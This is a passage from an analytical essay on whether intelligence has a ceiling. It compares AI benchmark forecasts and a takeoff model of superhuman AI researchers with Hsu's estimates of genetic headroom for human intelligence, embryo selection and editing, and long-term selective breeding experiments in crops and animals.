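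*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates when AI passes each level of human performance by placing groups of people on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On technical and scientific benchmarks, it finds that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecasts that they will reach top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. If so, going from average to top human performance would take about five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess.

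This result depends on which benchmarks are included. The analysis leaves out 8 of 38, mostly ones easy for people and hard for machines, and data on human performance are sparse. A later analysis, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), splits the index by type of ability and gets very different dates. In summer 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though this may reflect broad recall more than an ability to do science. On tasks that require a model to act on its own over many steps, they were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed average people but not experts, and on the current trend they would pass the top groups in 2027 and 2028. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes machines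 rapidly crossing the human range on well-specified tasks while people still lead in reliability over long tasks and in learning from few examples.

Benchmarks can also make the passage from ordinary to best human performance look faster than it was, because scores can't fall below zero or rise above 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that models spend very little time between those limits. If the questions are all of similar difficulty, a modest improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. The people who took the test may also differ in ability much more than their scores indicate.

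Even so, the narrow-range argument fits general ability better than it fits chess. Programs that hold a simple conversation date from the 1960s, so machines spent more than fifty years below the average person in general ability and look likely to spend about five between the average person and the best. In chess, they spent almost no time below the beginner and took 49 years to go from there to the champion's level. Part of the difference is money, since AI companies now spend far more on chips and researchers than anyone ever spent on chess programs. The five years may therefore reflect large budgets as much as a narrow human range.

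Developers have needed years to take machines from ordinary to best human performance in every case where both ends are well documented, and decades in most of them. This contradicts the version of the argument in which a machine matches the village idiot one week and Einstein the next. The record supports a more modest version. In the games where machines reached the best human level, they went on to exceed it, and a general system with enough resources can pass through much of the human range within a few years.

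### The researcher gap as a unit

Some forecasters use the gap in ability between people as a unit for describing machines. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow once AI systems do the work of AI research. Their "superhuman AI researcher" is as good as the best researcher at a leading AI company, but 30 times as fast and available in many copies. Their "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. They measure this gap as a ratio, so if the best researcher were three times as good as the median one, the machine would have to be nine times as good as the best.

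Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For "research taste" alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, it was 3.25 times. Two improvements of that size multiply the speed of progress by about ten (3.25²). They therefore estimate that the superhuman researcher would make progress 25 times as fast as humans alone, and the superintelligent one 250 times.

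They then convert the distance into time. Suppose the field has done 10 years' worth of research when a machine first matches the median researcher, and human researchers need 5 more years to build one that matches the best, which increases the total by half. If each further step of the same size also increases the total by half, two more steps bring it to 15 × 1.5², or about 34 years, which is 19 more years of human work. With AI systems speeding up the research, their simulation gives a median of about four months for those two steps.

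The result is very sensitive to the first step. If humans needed 10 years instead of 5 to get a machine from median to best, the same calculation would give 60 years of human work instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and they say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

The method avoids one mistake in the narrow-range argument because it starts from an estimate of how long developers would take to move a machine from median to best, instead of inferring this from the similarity of human brains. But it assumes that progress beyond the best human follows the same rule as progress within the human range. A later survey with 12 responses suggested that research taste rises at a fairly even rate between the median researcher and the top, which supports the rule within the human range but can't test it beyond that. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that ability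 shows no sign of levelling off among the best researchers, so it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the top of the human range. This is a good reason to expect that machines could exceed the best humans, but it doesn't show by how much.

The revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), keeps the same unit and defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. The word "virtually" matters because chess would fail this test. An average player has a rating of about 1500, roughly 1,400 points below Carlsen's record, so a superintelligent chess player would need a rating of more than 5600. Estimates for perfect play are around 3600, which is less than one full gap above Carlsen. People have been unable to beat machines at chess for years,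 but they could not have inferred this limit on machine performance from the distribution of human ratings.

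## How far could existing human gene variants raise intelligence?

We can learn more from differences between people about how much smarter the human brain could be than about how well chess could be played, because geneticists know something about why people differ. If thousands of gene variants each raise or lower intelligence slightly and their effects add up, we can calculate how far above average a person with all the favourable variants would be.

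### The best combination of alleles

Tossing 100 fair coins gives 50 heads on average, with an SD of 5, so 100 heads is 10 SD above average. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, the average rises to 90 and the SD falls to 3, so 100 heads is only 3.3 SD above average.

Favourable alleles work like heads. Suppose that L places in the genome, called loci, affect intelligence. Everyone has two copies of each locus, one from each parent, which makes 2L coins. If all the favourable alleles have the same frequency p and the same effect, and people inherit them independently, the average person has 2Lp of them, with an SD of √(2Lp(1 − p)). The best genotype has all 2L, which is 2L(1 − p) more than average. Dividing that by the SD gives the headroom:

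2L(1 − p) / √(2Lp(1 − p)) = √(2L(1 − p) / p)

The unit here is the SD of people's genetic totals. IQ varies more than those totals do, because upbringing, illness and luck also matter, so the same distance amounts to fewer SD of IQ. Because heritability is a ratio of variances, we convert by multiplying by its square root. With 10,000 loci and a heritability of 0.5, the results are:

| Frequency of favourable alleles | Harmful alleles in an average person | Headroom in genetic SD | Headroom in SD of IQ |
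|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 141 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 47 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 14 | 10 |

Frequency matters so much because an average person carries few harmful alleles when they are rare, which leaves less to improve. The number of loci matters less. Headroom grows with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many loci would give only ten times the headroom.

Some alleles surely have larger effects than others, which lowers the figures because a few alleles with large effects increase the spread between people more than the distance to the best genotype. Correcting for this means multiplying the headroom by the average effect divided by the root-mean-square effect, which is below one unless all effects are equal. If effects follow an exponential distribution, with many small ones and a few large ones, the ratio is about 0.71, and the last column of the table becomes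 71, 24 and 7. An IQ 7 SD above average is only slightly higher than the 6.3 SD that one person in eight billion should reach. So even if effects add up perfectly, the headroom could be very large or quite small, depending on how common the harmful alleles are.

Nobody has ever had the best genotype, but this is not evidence against any of these figures. Even if every favourable allele had a frequency of 0.99, the chance of inheriting all 20,000 copies would be about 1 in 10⁸⁷.

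### Where the 100 standard deviations came from

The physicist Stephen Hsu claimed in Nautilus that an ideal genome could put someone 100 SD above average in intelligence. He based this on an estimate of how many variants affect intelligence, which he explained in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). His team compared people's DNA at several hundred thousand SNPs, places where people's genomes commonly differ by a single letter. Because some SNPs affect IQ, two people whose IQs are far apart should differ at slightly more of them than two people with the same IQ. The number of extra differences per SD of IQ is roughly the number of alleles it takes to move someone by one SD.

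Hsu's slides on the same work, *Genetic architecture of intelligence from SNP distance measures*, list samples that included about 4,000 British 15-year-olds and 2,400 12-year-olds. The team found about 40 extra differences per SD. If N variants have harmful alleles with frequency q, the number of harmful alleles per person has an SD of about √(qN). Setting this equal to 40 gives qN = 1,600. N is then 16,000 if q is 0.1 and 8,000 if q is 0.2, and Hsu settled on roughly 10,000.

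But the team had to detect those 40 differences against a background of about 261,000 between any two people, and that background varied by about 1,500 from pair to pair. Averaging over many pairs reduced the random error only to between 50 and 100 SNPs, which Hsu acknowledged was somewhat larger than the signal. He argued that the result still gives an upper bound, since far more than 10,000 variants would have produced a clear signal. That bound is loose, because a true figure of 100 SNPs per SD might have been hard to distinguish from noise. The number of variants grows with the square of this figure, so 100 SNPs per SD would mean about six times as many variants as 40 per SD.

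Hsu inferred a minimum number of variants from other researchers' failure to find any with large effects. If only a few variants mattered, their effects would be large and easy to detect. According to Nautilus, the largest effect known at the time was less than one IQ point, so there must be at least thousands of variants. The number is still uncertain. *Superbabies Putting the Pieces Together*, an online post on genetic enhancement, says that scores for traits of this kind typically use tens of thousands of genes. People have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the post presumably means variants, and a score can spread one variant's effect over several neighbours.

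Hsu then used his estimate to calculate how far intelligence could rise. With N variants, he wrote, one SD of intelligence corresponds to about √N extra favourable alleles, or 100 if N is 10,000. Someone with essentially all 10,000 favourable alleles would then be about 100 SD above average. Hsu noted that he had left out allele frequency for simplicity, but including it changes the answer considerably. Counting each variant once, as he did, gives 100 SD only when favourable and harmful alleles are equally common.

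Hsu had reason to think they aren't. In his samples, two people with low scores tended to differ from each other at more SNPs than two people with high scores did. We would expect this if harmful alleles are rare and scattered, so that low scorers carry more of them but in different places. The pattern doesn't show how much of the difference between people such alleles explain. He illustrated the idea with a toy model of 10,000 variants, each with a harmful allele at a frequency of 0.1. An average person carries 1,000 harmful alleles, someone 3 SD above average carries about 900, and someone 3 SD below carries about 1,100.

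One SD in this model is therefore about 33 alleles, and an average person has 1,000 alleles that lower intelligence. Removing all of them would raise intelligence by about 30 SD, less than a third of the figure Hsu made famous. (The formula gives 47 SD for the same frequency because it counts both copies of each locus.) The model treats all differences in intelligence between people as genetic. With a heritability of 0.5, the gain falls to a little over 20 SD.

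Even the corrected figure is far above the most intelligent humans so far. Hsu put the mathematician John von Neumann at about 6 SD above average. In the toy model, von Neumann would have had about 200 fewer harmful alleles than an average person but still carried about 800. Hsu's broader conclusion, that existing alleles could combine to produce someone far more intelligent than anyone yet born, depends on whether adding up the alleles' effects still works so far from the average, not on the number 100.

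### Does the line stay straight?

In the toy model, nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful alleles, and the calculation describes a person who carries none. A departure from linearity too slight to detect within the human range might greatly change the result for that person. Suppose that losing the first 33 harmful alleles raises ability by one SD, and each further 33 adds 5% less than the previous 33. Losing 99 would then raise ability by 2.85 SD instead of 3, a difference of about two IQ points, but losing all 1,000 would raise it by about 16 SD instead of 30. If the gains shrank by 10% each time, the total would be less than 10 SD.

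IQ scores would be especially bad at revealing such a curve, because test makers fit them to a bell curve and the number of favourable alleles people carry also follows one. If each extra favourable allele raised ability, but by less than the one before, fitting the scores to a bell curve would stretch the top of the scale and make the relationship look straight. A straight line within the human range therefore partly results from how test makers construct the scale.

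Hsu gave several reasons to expect that the effects of gene variants on intelligence mostly add up. Relatives resemble one another in IQ roughly in proportion to the share of genes they have in common. In the studies he cited, the correlation was 0.82 for identical twins raised together, 0.47 for ordinary siblings raised together and 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same family. If intelligence depended mainly on rare combinations of variants, identical twins, who share every combination, would resemble each other far more than twice as much as siblings do. Natural selection also acts mostly on the separate effects of variants, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations. Breeders successfully predict milk yield and other traits with models that just add up the effects of variants.

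Research on height supports him too. Hill (2012), in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, describes studies that relied on chance differences in how much of their genome sibling pairs share. The larger study estimated the heritability of height at 86%. It found little sign that genes on different chromosomes interact, and longer chromosomes explained proportionally more of the variation, as expected if very many small effects add up.

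Hsu also argued that if two alleles interact but each has a frequency of only 10%, few people carry both, so the interaction contributes little to the differences between people. He pointed out that this would be true even if genes interacted strongly inside each person. In his words, biology may consist of "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets", and people differ mostly in how much they have of each gadget.

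This explains why simple sums predict differences between people so well, but it also weakens the case for extrapolating from them. If simple sums work even when genes interact strongly, their success can't show that the interactions are unimportant. Researchers estimate an allele's effect by averaging over people who, in Hsu's model, also carry about a thousand other harmful alleles. Nobody has measured what the same allele does in a genome that has almost none. Its effect could be different there, just as speeding up the slowest machine in a bottling plant raises output only until another machine becomes the slowest.

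In the comments on *How to Make Superbabies*, a post about ways to enhance embryos, a reader raised a similar worry: two variants might each protect against a different autoimmune disease but together leave the immune system too weak to fight a cold. The reply was that most variants are additive and that this is one of the most widely replicated results in the field. That is true of the differences among people alive today, but it doesn't settle the reader's question of what would happen if someone had all the protective variants at once.

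Height shows how badly the calculation can go wrong. Hsu found about the same number of SNPs per SD for height as for intelligence, so his toy model should apply to both. Men average about 1.78 metres with an SD of about 7 centimetres, so adding 30 SD would make a man 3.9 metres tall. With normal proportions, he would weigh more than ten times as much as an average man, but the cross-section of his leg bones would be less than five times as large. Adding 100 SD would make him nearly nine metres tall. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall, or about 13 SD above average. He grew that tall because of an overactive pituitary gland, and he needed leg braces to walk.

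The brain may not have a limit as close as the one gravity sets for the skeleton, but the additive model cannot predict any such limit, because it leaves out bones, blood supply and energy. If the variants that raise intelligence mostly correct faults in the brain, the gains should end once those faults are corrected. If they mostly enlarge the brain, which already uses about a fifth of the body's energy, the gains might continue for longer but put a growing strain on the rest of the body.

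Biologists' most common objection is pleiotropy, the influence of one variant on several traits. In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, the biologist PZ Myers compares Hsu to a novice car designer who picks every component for speed and ends up with seats, steering and brakes that nobody would want. Myers adds that 10,000 genes would be half of all human genes, so many of them must do other jobs. Hsu's figure counts variants, several of which may affect the same gene, but a variant that slightly improves reasoning might still affect the heart or the immune system.

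The analogy is a good argument against the complete set of favourable alleles but a weaker one against a partial set, because Hsu's conclusion would hold even if most of the large headroom in his model were unusable. If only 200 of the 1,000 harmful alleles could safely be removed, an average person would still reach about von Neumann's level. Some changes might also improve health. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long analysis on the website Gwern.net, reports that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of disease.

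Extrapolations become less trustworthy the further they go. In Hsu's model, raising intelligence a few standard deviations (SD) above the smartest humans so far would require changing only a minority of the alleles. Breeders have changed some traits much more, producing maize strains whose oil content differs by 32 of the original SD. But the only support for a 30 SD increase in intelligence is the assumption that the effects of alleles keep adding up.

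### Picking the best of ten embryos

People can do far less with existing variants today. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic can read the DNA of each from a few cells. The clinic can then calculate a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the estimated effects of the alleles it carries. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much choosing among embryos could raise IQ. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and assumed that embryos from the same parents differ in genetic potential with an SD of 7.5 IQ points. On that assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos instead of a random one adds 11.5 points on average. Hsu had given a more optimistic estimate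 of 15 points, which is one SD in the general population.

A short formula shows where such estimates come from:

gain = i × 15 × √(R² / 2)

R² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score captures. We divide it by two because genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population. The number i is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in SD. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom's result corresponds to an R² of 0.5, which a score would reach if it captured every additive genetic difference and heritability were 0.5.

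Actual scores capture much less. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the R² of a current score for IQ at 4.9% when researchers compare siblings. He estimates that even an ideal score of the same type could reach only 14%. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used studies of unrelated people, which gave a higher ceiling of 33%. With ten embryos, these figures lead to very different gains:

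| Share of IQ differences captured | Basis | Gain from best of ten, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 11.5 |
| 33% | Ceiling from unrelated people | 9 |
| 14% | Ceiling from siblings | 6 |
| 4.9% | A current score, tested in siblings | 3.6 |

The relevant comparisons are between siblings, because a clinic chooses among sibling embryos. In the general population, a score can predict IQ partly because it identifies families. Parents who carry alleles associated with longer education also tend to own more books and live near better schools, and their children benefit from both. Siblings share these advantages, so they can't explain why one sibling has a higher IQ than another. Gusev's ceiling may still be somewhat too low, because large genetic studies often use short, unreliable tests whose errors hide part of the genetic effect. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*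 estimates that better tests would raise its own ceiling from 33% to 44%.

In 2019, Karavani and colleagues studied the gains expected from embryo selection. Gusev reports that they derived these gains from breeding theory, checked them against data from large families and found that selection had limited use for traits such as IQ. *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley* gives their average gain for IQ as about three points. For comparison, Gusev notes that when the same person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the scores differ by eight points on average.

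More embryos don't help much. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates gains of about 2 IQ points with two embryos, 6 with ten, 10.5 with a hundred and 11.5 with two hundred. Few couples have even ten, and the best one may be lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. Allowing for such losses, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated a realistic gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points with the polygenic scores available in 2016.

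Companies have since begun to sell IQ predictions for embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a predictor from Herasight as raising IQ by 6 to 9 points. With ten embryos, a gain of 6 points would require a score about as good as Gusev's ceiling, and a gain of 9 would require one twice as good. With twenty embryos, a score that captured about 21% of the variance in IQ would be enough for 9 points.

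Hsu expected faster progress, predicting in 2014 that data on about a million people would be enough to capture 60 or 70% of the differences in intelligence, perhaps within a decade. The headroom could still be large even though current scores are inaccurate. If intelligence depends on many tiny effects, each is hard to measure, but together they leave more room above the average than a few large effects would. Low heritability would shrink the headroom. If the true additive heritability were only 14%, the 47 genetic SD in the first table would convert to about 18 SD of IQ instead of 33.

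Geneticists also don't fully understand what these scores measure. Gusev describes a 2022 study of British adults in which alleles associated with higher IQ in their carriers tended to be associated with lower IQ in the carriers' children who did not inherit them. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. He suspects an unknown source of bias rather than a real reversal. Until someone finds it, a sum of thousands of published effects could include many that are partly spurious.

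### Repeated selection and gene editing

Choosing among one couple's embryos can't bring together alleles that neither parent has. Iterated embryo selection would get around this by breeding embryos with each other in the laboratory. As *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes the procedure from Shulman and Bostrom, it has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
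2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large changes have accumulated.

If every round added 11.5 points, eight rounds would bring the average embryo to about the level that one person in eight billion reaches today, and this might take four years. At 6 points per round, it would take sixteen rounds. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that the gains never shrink. As favourable alleles become universal among the embryos, the embryos differ less, so each round of selection adds less. The scores also become less accurate, because many SNPs in a score only lie close to a variant that affects intelligence, and each round of breeding separates some of them from it. Shulman and Bostrom add that inbreeding would be harmful unless the process started with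 many donors or used some of its selection to remove harmful recessive alleles.

Nobody can yet carry out these steps with human cells. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is the difficulty of making sperm and eggs from stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

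Gene editing could in principle reach the best genotype directly, by changing harmful alleles one at a time. In an early calculation, *Embryo editing*, also on Gwern.net, added up the effects of the 15 strongest variants from a 2015 study and found that editing them would add about 6 points. Editing the next 15 as well would bring the total to about 14, more than anyone could gain by choosing among ten embryos.

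Those numbers are probably too high. The 15 variants had the largest estimated effects in the study partly by luck, because random error inflates some estimates and those are more likely to top the list. Editing also requires knowing which variants cause the effect. Embryo selection can rely on a SNP that is merely close to the causal variant, because parents usually pass on the two together, but editing only that SNP would achieve nothing.

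Making many edits is also a problem. *Superbabies Putting the Pieces Together* states that no approved gene therapy targets more than one gene and that every known editing method sometimes alters DNA in the wrong place. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of causing serious damage, an embryo would have about a 97% chance of avoiding such damage after 30 edits. After the 1,000 edits needed to remove every harmful allele in Hsu's toy model, that chance would be only about 37%. With a 1% risk per edit, it would be about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 edits.

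## How far has selective breeding moved plants and animals beyond their original range?

The claim that existing gene variants could raise human intelligence by dozens of standard deviations (SD) depends on the variants' effects continuing to add up far outside the human range. Nobody has tested this in people, but breeders have tested something similar in plants and animals for more than a century. They breed extreme individuals, select again among the offspring, and repeat until the whole population lies outside its original range.

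### One generation, then twenty

Breeders predict the effect of a single round of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

Here R is the offspring's gain over the old average, h² is the heritability, and S is the selection differential, which is the parents' margin over the same average.

In *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs*, Castro, Yancoskie and colleagues (2019) describe breeding mice for shin bones that were long for the animal's body mass, using the top 15 to 20% of each generation as parents. In one line, the parents typically exceeded the average by 0.73 SD and the offspring by 0.29 SD, which makes the heritability 0.29 / 0.73, or about 0.4. The rest of the parents' advantage came from factors such as food, chance and gene combinations that reproduction breaks up.

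Twenty such generations would add up to 5.8 SD, and the mice gained 5.3. On a bell curve, only about one mouse in 15 million of the original population would have reached the new average. Each line started with just 14 breeding pairs, so 28 animals carried enough variation to take their descendants beyond the range normally found in a population of millions. The gain of 5.3 SD made the bones only 13% longer, because shin length varies little among mice.

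### A century of maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began to breed maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. He divided an ordinary variety, Burr's White, into four lines and selected them for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each year the breeders analysed individual ears and planted seed from about one in five. The experiment had passed 100 generations by the time *From Means to QTL* (Dudley 2007) described its history.

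In the high-oil line of maize, oil content rose from about 47 grams per kilogram of kernel at the start to 224 grams by generation 100. By generation 61, the line's average was already higher than that of any known maize not selected for oil.

The 32 or 34 SD often cited as the distance selection moved maize in this experiment is the gap between the high and low lines. In generation 61, the two oil lines were 140.6 grams apart, or 34 times the original SD of about 4.1 grams, and part of that gap came from the fall of the low line. The high line alone was about 28 SD above the original average in generation 65. By generation 100 it was about 43 SD above, which exceeds the cited figure but took decades longer to reach.

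Progress in the high-oil line slowed only from 2.2 grams per generation in the first nine generations to 1.6 in the last forty, even though heritability, calculated from the response to selection, fell from 0.50 to 0.08. By the breeder's equation, the chosen ears must have exceeded the average by about 4 grams at first and about 20 later. As the average rose, the ears came to differ more from one another in grams, which mostly made up for the lower heritability.

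The low lines stopped responding to selection after generation 76. The low-oil line had almost no oil left to lose, and Hill suggests in his 2010 review that the low-protein line had reached the minimum protein a seed needs to be viable.

After 48 generations, the breeders tested whether the lines still had genetic variation by taking seed from each line and selecting in the opposite direction. Oil content fell readily in the reversed high-oil line, which could not have happened if every plant in the high-oil line had carried the same alleles. Seven generations later, the breeders selected part of the reversed line for high oil again, and its oil content rose. So a population far outside its original range still contained alleles for both more and less oil.

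Between generations 65 and 100, oil in the high line rose from 161 to 224 grams per kilogram while starch fell from 435 to 336. Starch makes up around 72% of a modern kernel, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*. Oil, starch and protein are shares of the same kernel, so one share can't grow unless another shrinks. The breeders changed the kernel's composition, which is easier than making a plant that produces more of everything.

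Breeders in China repeated the Illinois result with a different maize population, raising its oil content from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 rounds of selection. Oil content rose more than three times as fast per round as it had in Illinois.

Dudley argues that oil content rose for so long mainly because many places in the genome affect it and because the favourable alleles were rare in Burr's White, with an average frequency of about 0.2. Hill's 2012 review reports at least 50 such places, none of which accounts for more than 2% of the gap between the high and low lines. By the additive formula for headroom, a trait can rise six times as many SD when its favourable alleles have a frequency of 0.2 as when they have a frequency of 0.9, all else being equal.

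That explanation relies on hindsight, because geneticists inferred the frequency partly from how far the line had risen. They lowered their estimate from 0.25 to 0.20 as it kept rising. Nobody could have worked out the frequency from the ears Hopkins had in 1896, and Dudley concludes that the progress was much greater than anyone could have predicted.

### Chickens, mice and flies

Better feed and care can look like genetic progress, so the best evidence comes from raising old and new breeds side by side. Researchers can do this with broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, because they have kept an unselected population going since 1957. Hill, in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals*, a review from 2008, gives the weights of males at eight weeks:

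| | Feed of 1957 | Feed of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds of 1957 | 921 g | 1,009 g |
| Birds of 2001 | 3,173 g | 4,402 g |

On the old feed, the modern birds weighed more than three times as much as the old ones. Modern feed added only 10% to the weight of the old birds but 39% to that of the modern ones. The Illinois high-protein line likewise began to improve almost twice as fast once the breeders gave it nitrogen fertiliser, because an allele for high protein can't raise a plant's protein content if the plant lacks the nitrogen to make the protein.

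The longest selection experiment on mice began in 1969 at Dummerstorf in Germany. *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse* (Palma-Vera, Reyer and colleagues, 2022) describes five lines selected for more than 140 generations and an unselected line from the same founders. Two lines have litters of more than 20 pups, about twice the usual number. One line has almost tripled in weight, and another can run three times as far on a treadmill without training. Apart from the heaviest line, which is obese, the selected mice show no obvious harm to their health or lifespan. More than 89% of the variants in the selected lines also occur in the unselected one, so the extreme traits come largely from new combinations of old alleles.

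In 1996, Kenneth Weber reported an experiment in which he selected fruit flies for flying speed in a wind tunnel. He bred from the fastest 4.5% of a large population for 100 generations, and their average speed rose from about 2 to 170 centimetres per second. It was still rising at the end, but more slowly. When the selected flies competed with unselected ones, they survived and reproduced as well or nearly as well. In groups that he stopped selecting, speed barely fell. However, the starting average of 2 centimetres per second suggests that most of the original flies made almost no headway, so some of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to fly into the wind.

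| Population | Period of selection | Average compared with the original or unselected population |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, shin length | 20 generations | 1.13 times |
| Mice, litter size | over 140 generations | about 2 times |
| Mice, running distance | over 100 generations | 3 times |
| Broilers, weight on the same modern feed | 44 years | 4.4 times |
| Maize, oil content | 100 generations | 4.8 times |
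| Fruit flies, speed in a wind tunnel | 100 generations | 85 times |

### Slow horses and lame birds

Racehorses seem to be a counterexample. Breeders pay large sums for fast stallions, yet winning times in the Kentucky Derby have changed little since about 1950, and the record dates from 1973. Greyhound times show a similar pattern. Hill doubts that selection has been weak, because breeders prize winners as sires. He also doubts that a lack of genetic variation is the cause, because although Thoroughbreds descend from few founders, two centuries of mutation should have supplied more. He finds a physiological limit unconvincing too, since cheetahs run faster and genes determine physiology. He prefers the explanation, which he calls weak, that mutations do occur but all of them make horses slower.

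Later research found that the horses were still improving. Sharman and Wilson (2023), in *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses*, analysed almost 700,000 performances in British races by about 77,000 horses. The genetic component of speed rose at sprint, middle and long distances, by more than chance could explain. At sprint distances, the gain was 0.009 yards per second per year, or about 0.05% of a sprinter's speed of roughly 18 yards per second. By comparison, the weight of broilers rose by more than 2% a year in the 1990s.

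Sharman and Wilson attribute the slow pace to low heritability and the long time between generations, and suspect that selection is weaker than people assumed. They put heritability at about 0.12 for sprints and 0.07 for long races, so parents one SD faster than average would have sprinters only 0.12 SD faster than average. These findings show that the breed is still getting faster, but it could still be slowly approaching a limit. Low heritability could mean that most of the useful genetic variation has gone, or merely that jockeys, training and luck strongly affect race times.

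Inbreeding adds to the problem. *Demographic change and selection patterns in thoroughbred racing horses* (Asadollahpour Nanaei, Seguin-Orlando and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 80% of the breed's gene pool traces to 31 horses. It estimates that the breed's effective population size, which determines how fast chance removes genetic variation, has fallen about sixfold since around 1925, although only two of the genomes it used come from the early period. Horses with long stretches of DNA where both copies are identical are less likely to ever race, and inherited disorders of muscle, bone and lung persist in the breed.

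Fast growth has also harmed the birds. In the comparison of 1957 and 2001 broilers, 6.8% of the modern birds died within eight weeks, against 4.0% of the old ones. Leg problems were getting worse until breeders began to select against them. According to a breeding company's figures, by 2005 75% of birds from modern lines had good legs, compared with 68% in related lines left unselected since 1972, even though the modern birds were more than twice as heavy. In dairy cows, fertility fell by around 1% a year while milk yields climbed, and breeders have since given fertility more weight. Much of the damage came from selecting for one trait and ignoring the rest. Breeders could repair some of it by selecting for other traits too, but each trait they add weakens selection for the original one.

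The harm from selective breeding also varies from trait to trait. Trotta, Calboli and colleagues (2007) bred fruit flies for smaller wings and cells and found no effect on the flies' survival or speed of development (*Fitness variation in response to artificial selection for reduced cell area*).

### What brings selection to a stop

A selection limit is the point at which continued selection no longer changes the trait. The simplest cause is that the population runs out of useful variation. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how population size affects this. If N is the effective population size, chance removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the genetic variation each generation, because some alleles fail to get passed on. With an N of 50, the loss is 1% per generation. If the first generation of selection adds one unit, the second adds 0.99, the third about 0.98, and so on. The endless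 sum of these gains is 100 units, or in general

total response = 2N × response in the first generation

This assumes that very many genes each have a tiny effect. If a few genes matter most, selection itself uses up the variation faster.

Every line of the Illinois maize was more than 80% inbred by generation 70, which corresponds to an N of about 22 at most. At 2.2 grams per generation, the rule roughly implies that the original variation should have raised oil content by less than 100 grams per kilogram, but the actual rise was 177. The calculation ignores the growing spread between ears, so it may exaggerate the shortfall. But Hill similarly concludes that although most of the rise came from variation in the founding plants, part of it must have come from mutations that arose after 1896.

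New mutations add variation equal to a heritability of about 0.1% per generation, which is tiny but accumulates. Researchers selected for high and low weight in mice so inbred that they were genetically almost identical. After 50 generations, the high and low lines differed by about 20% of the average weight, and all of that difference must have come from new mutations. Large populations benefit most because they produce more mutations and lose fewer of them by chance, which is probably one reason Weber's flies kept improving.

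Interactions between genes may also give selection more variation to act on. In one chicken experiment, a variant had a large effect on weight in birds with certain other alleles and no effect in birds without them. If selection makes such alleles more common, variants that had no effect may start to affect the trait. Dudley thinks these interactions helped the Illinois lines respond to selection, because crosses between high-oil and low-oil plants had less oil than the midpoint between their parents. But a later analysis of a cross between the two lines found that the genes for oil had essentially additive effects. Interactions between old variants also can't explain progress in mice that started with almost no variation.

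Selection can also stop working while plenty of genetic variation remains. Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015), in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, bred maize for early and late flowering. The early families kept responding for 16 generations, but most of the late ones stopped after seven. Plants in the late families still differed genetically, but the latest-flowering plants had reduced fertility and left no seed for the next generation. One family kept flowering later until it could no longer produce viable offspring before the season ended. The length of the French summer limited selection as much as the plants' genes did.

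Natural selection can oppose the breeder in a less visible way. B. H. Yoo selected fruit flies for more bristles on the abdomen, and the number rose for 80 generations. When he stopped selecting, it dropped sharply because some alleles that added bristles also reduced fitness. Such a population stays at its new level only while the breeder keeps selecting, and it may stop changing when artificial and natural selection balance.

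### Breeding for brains

Animals also respond to selection on behaviour. *Selection for long and short sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster* describes breeding fruit flies until the longest- and shortest-sleeping populations differed by about ten hours a night, with little effect on lifespan. A few experiments have selected for learning or brain size.

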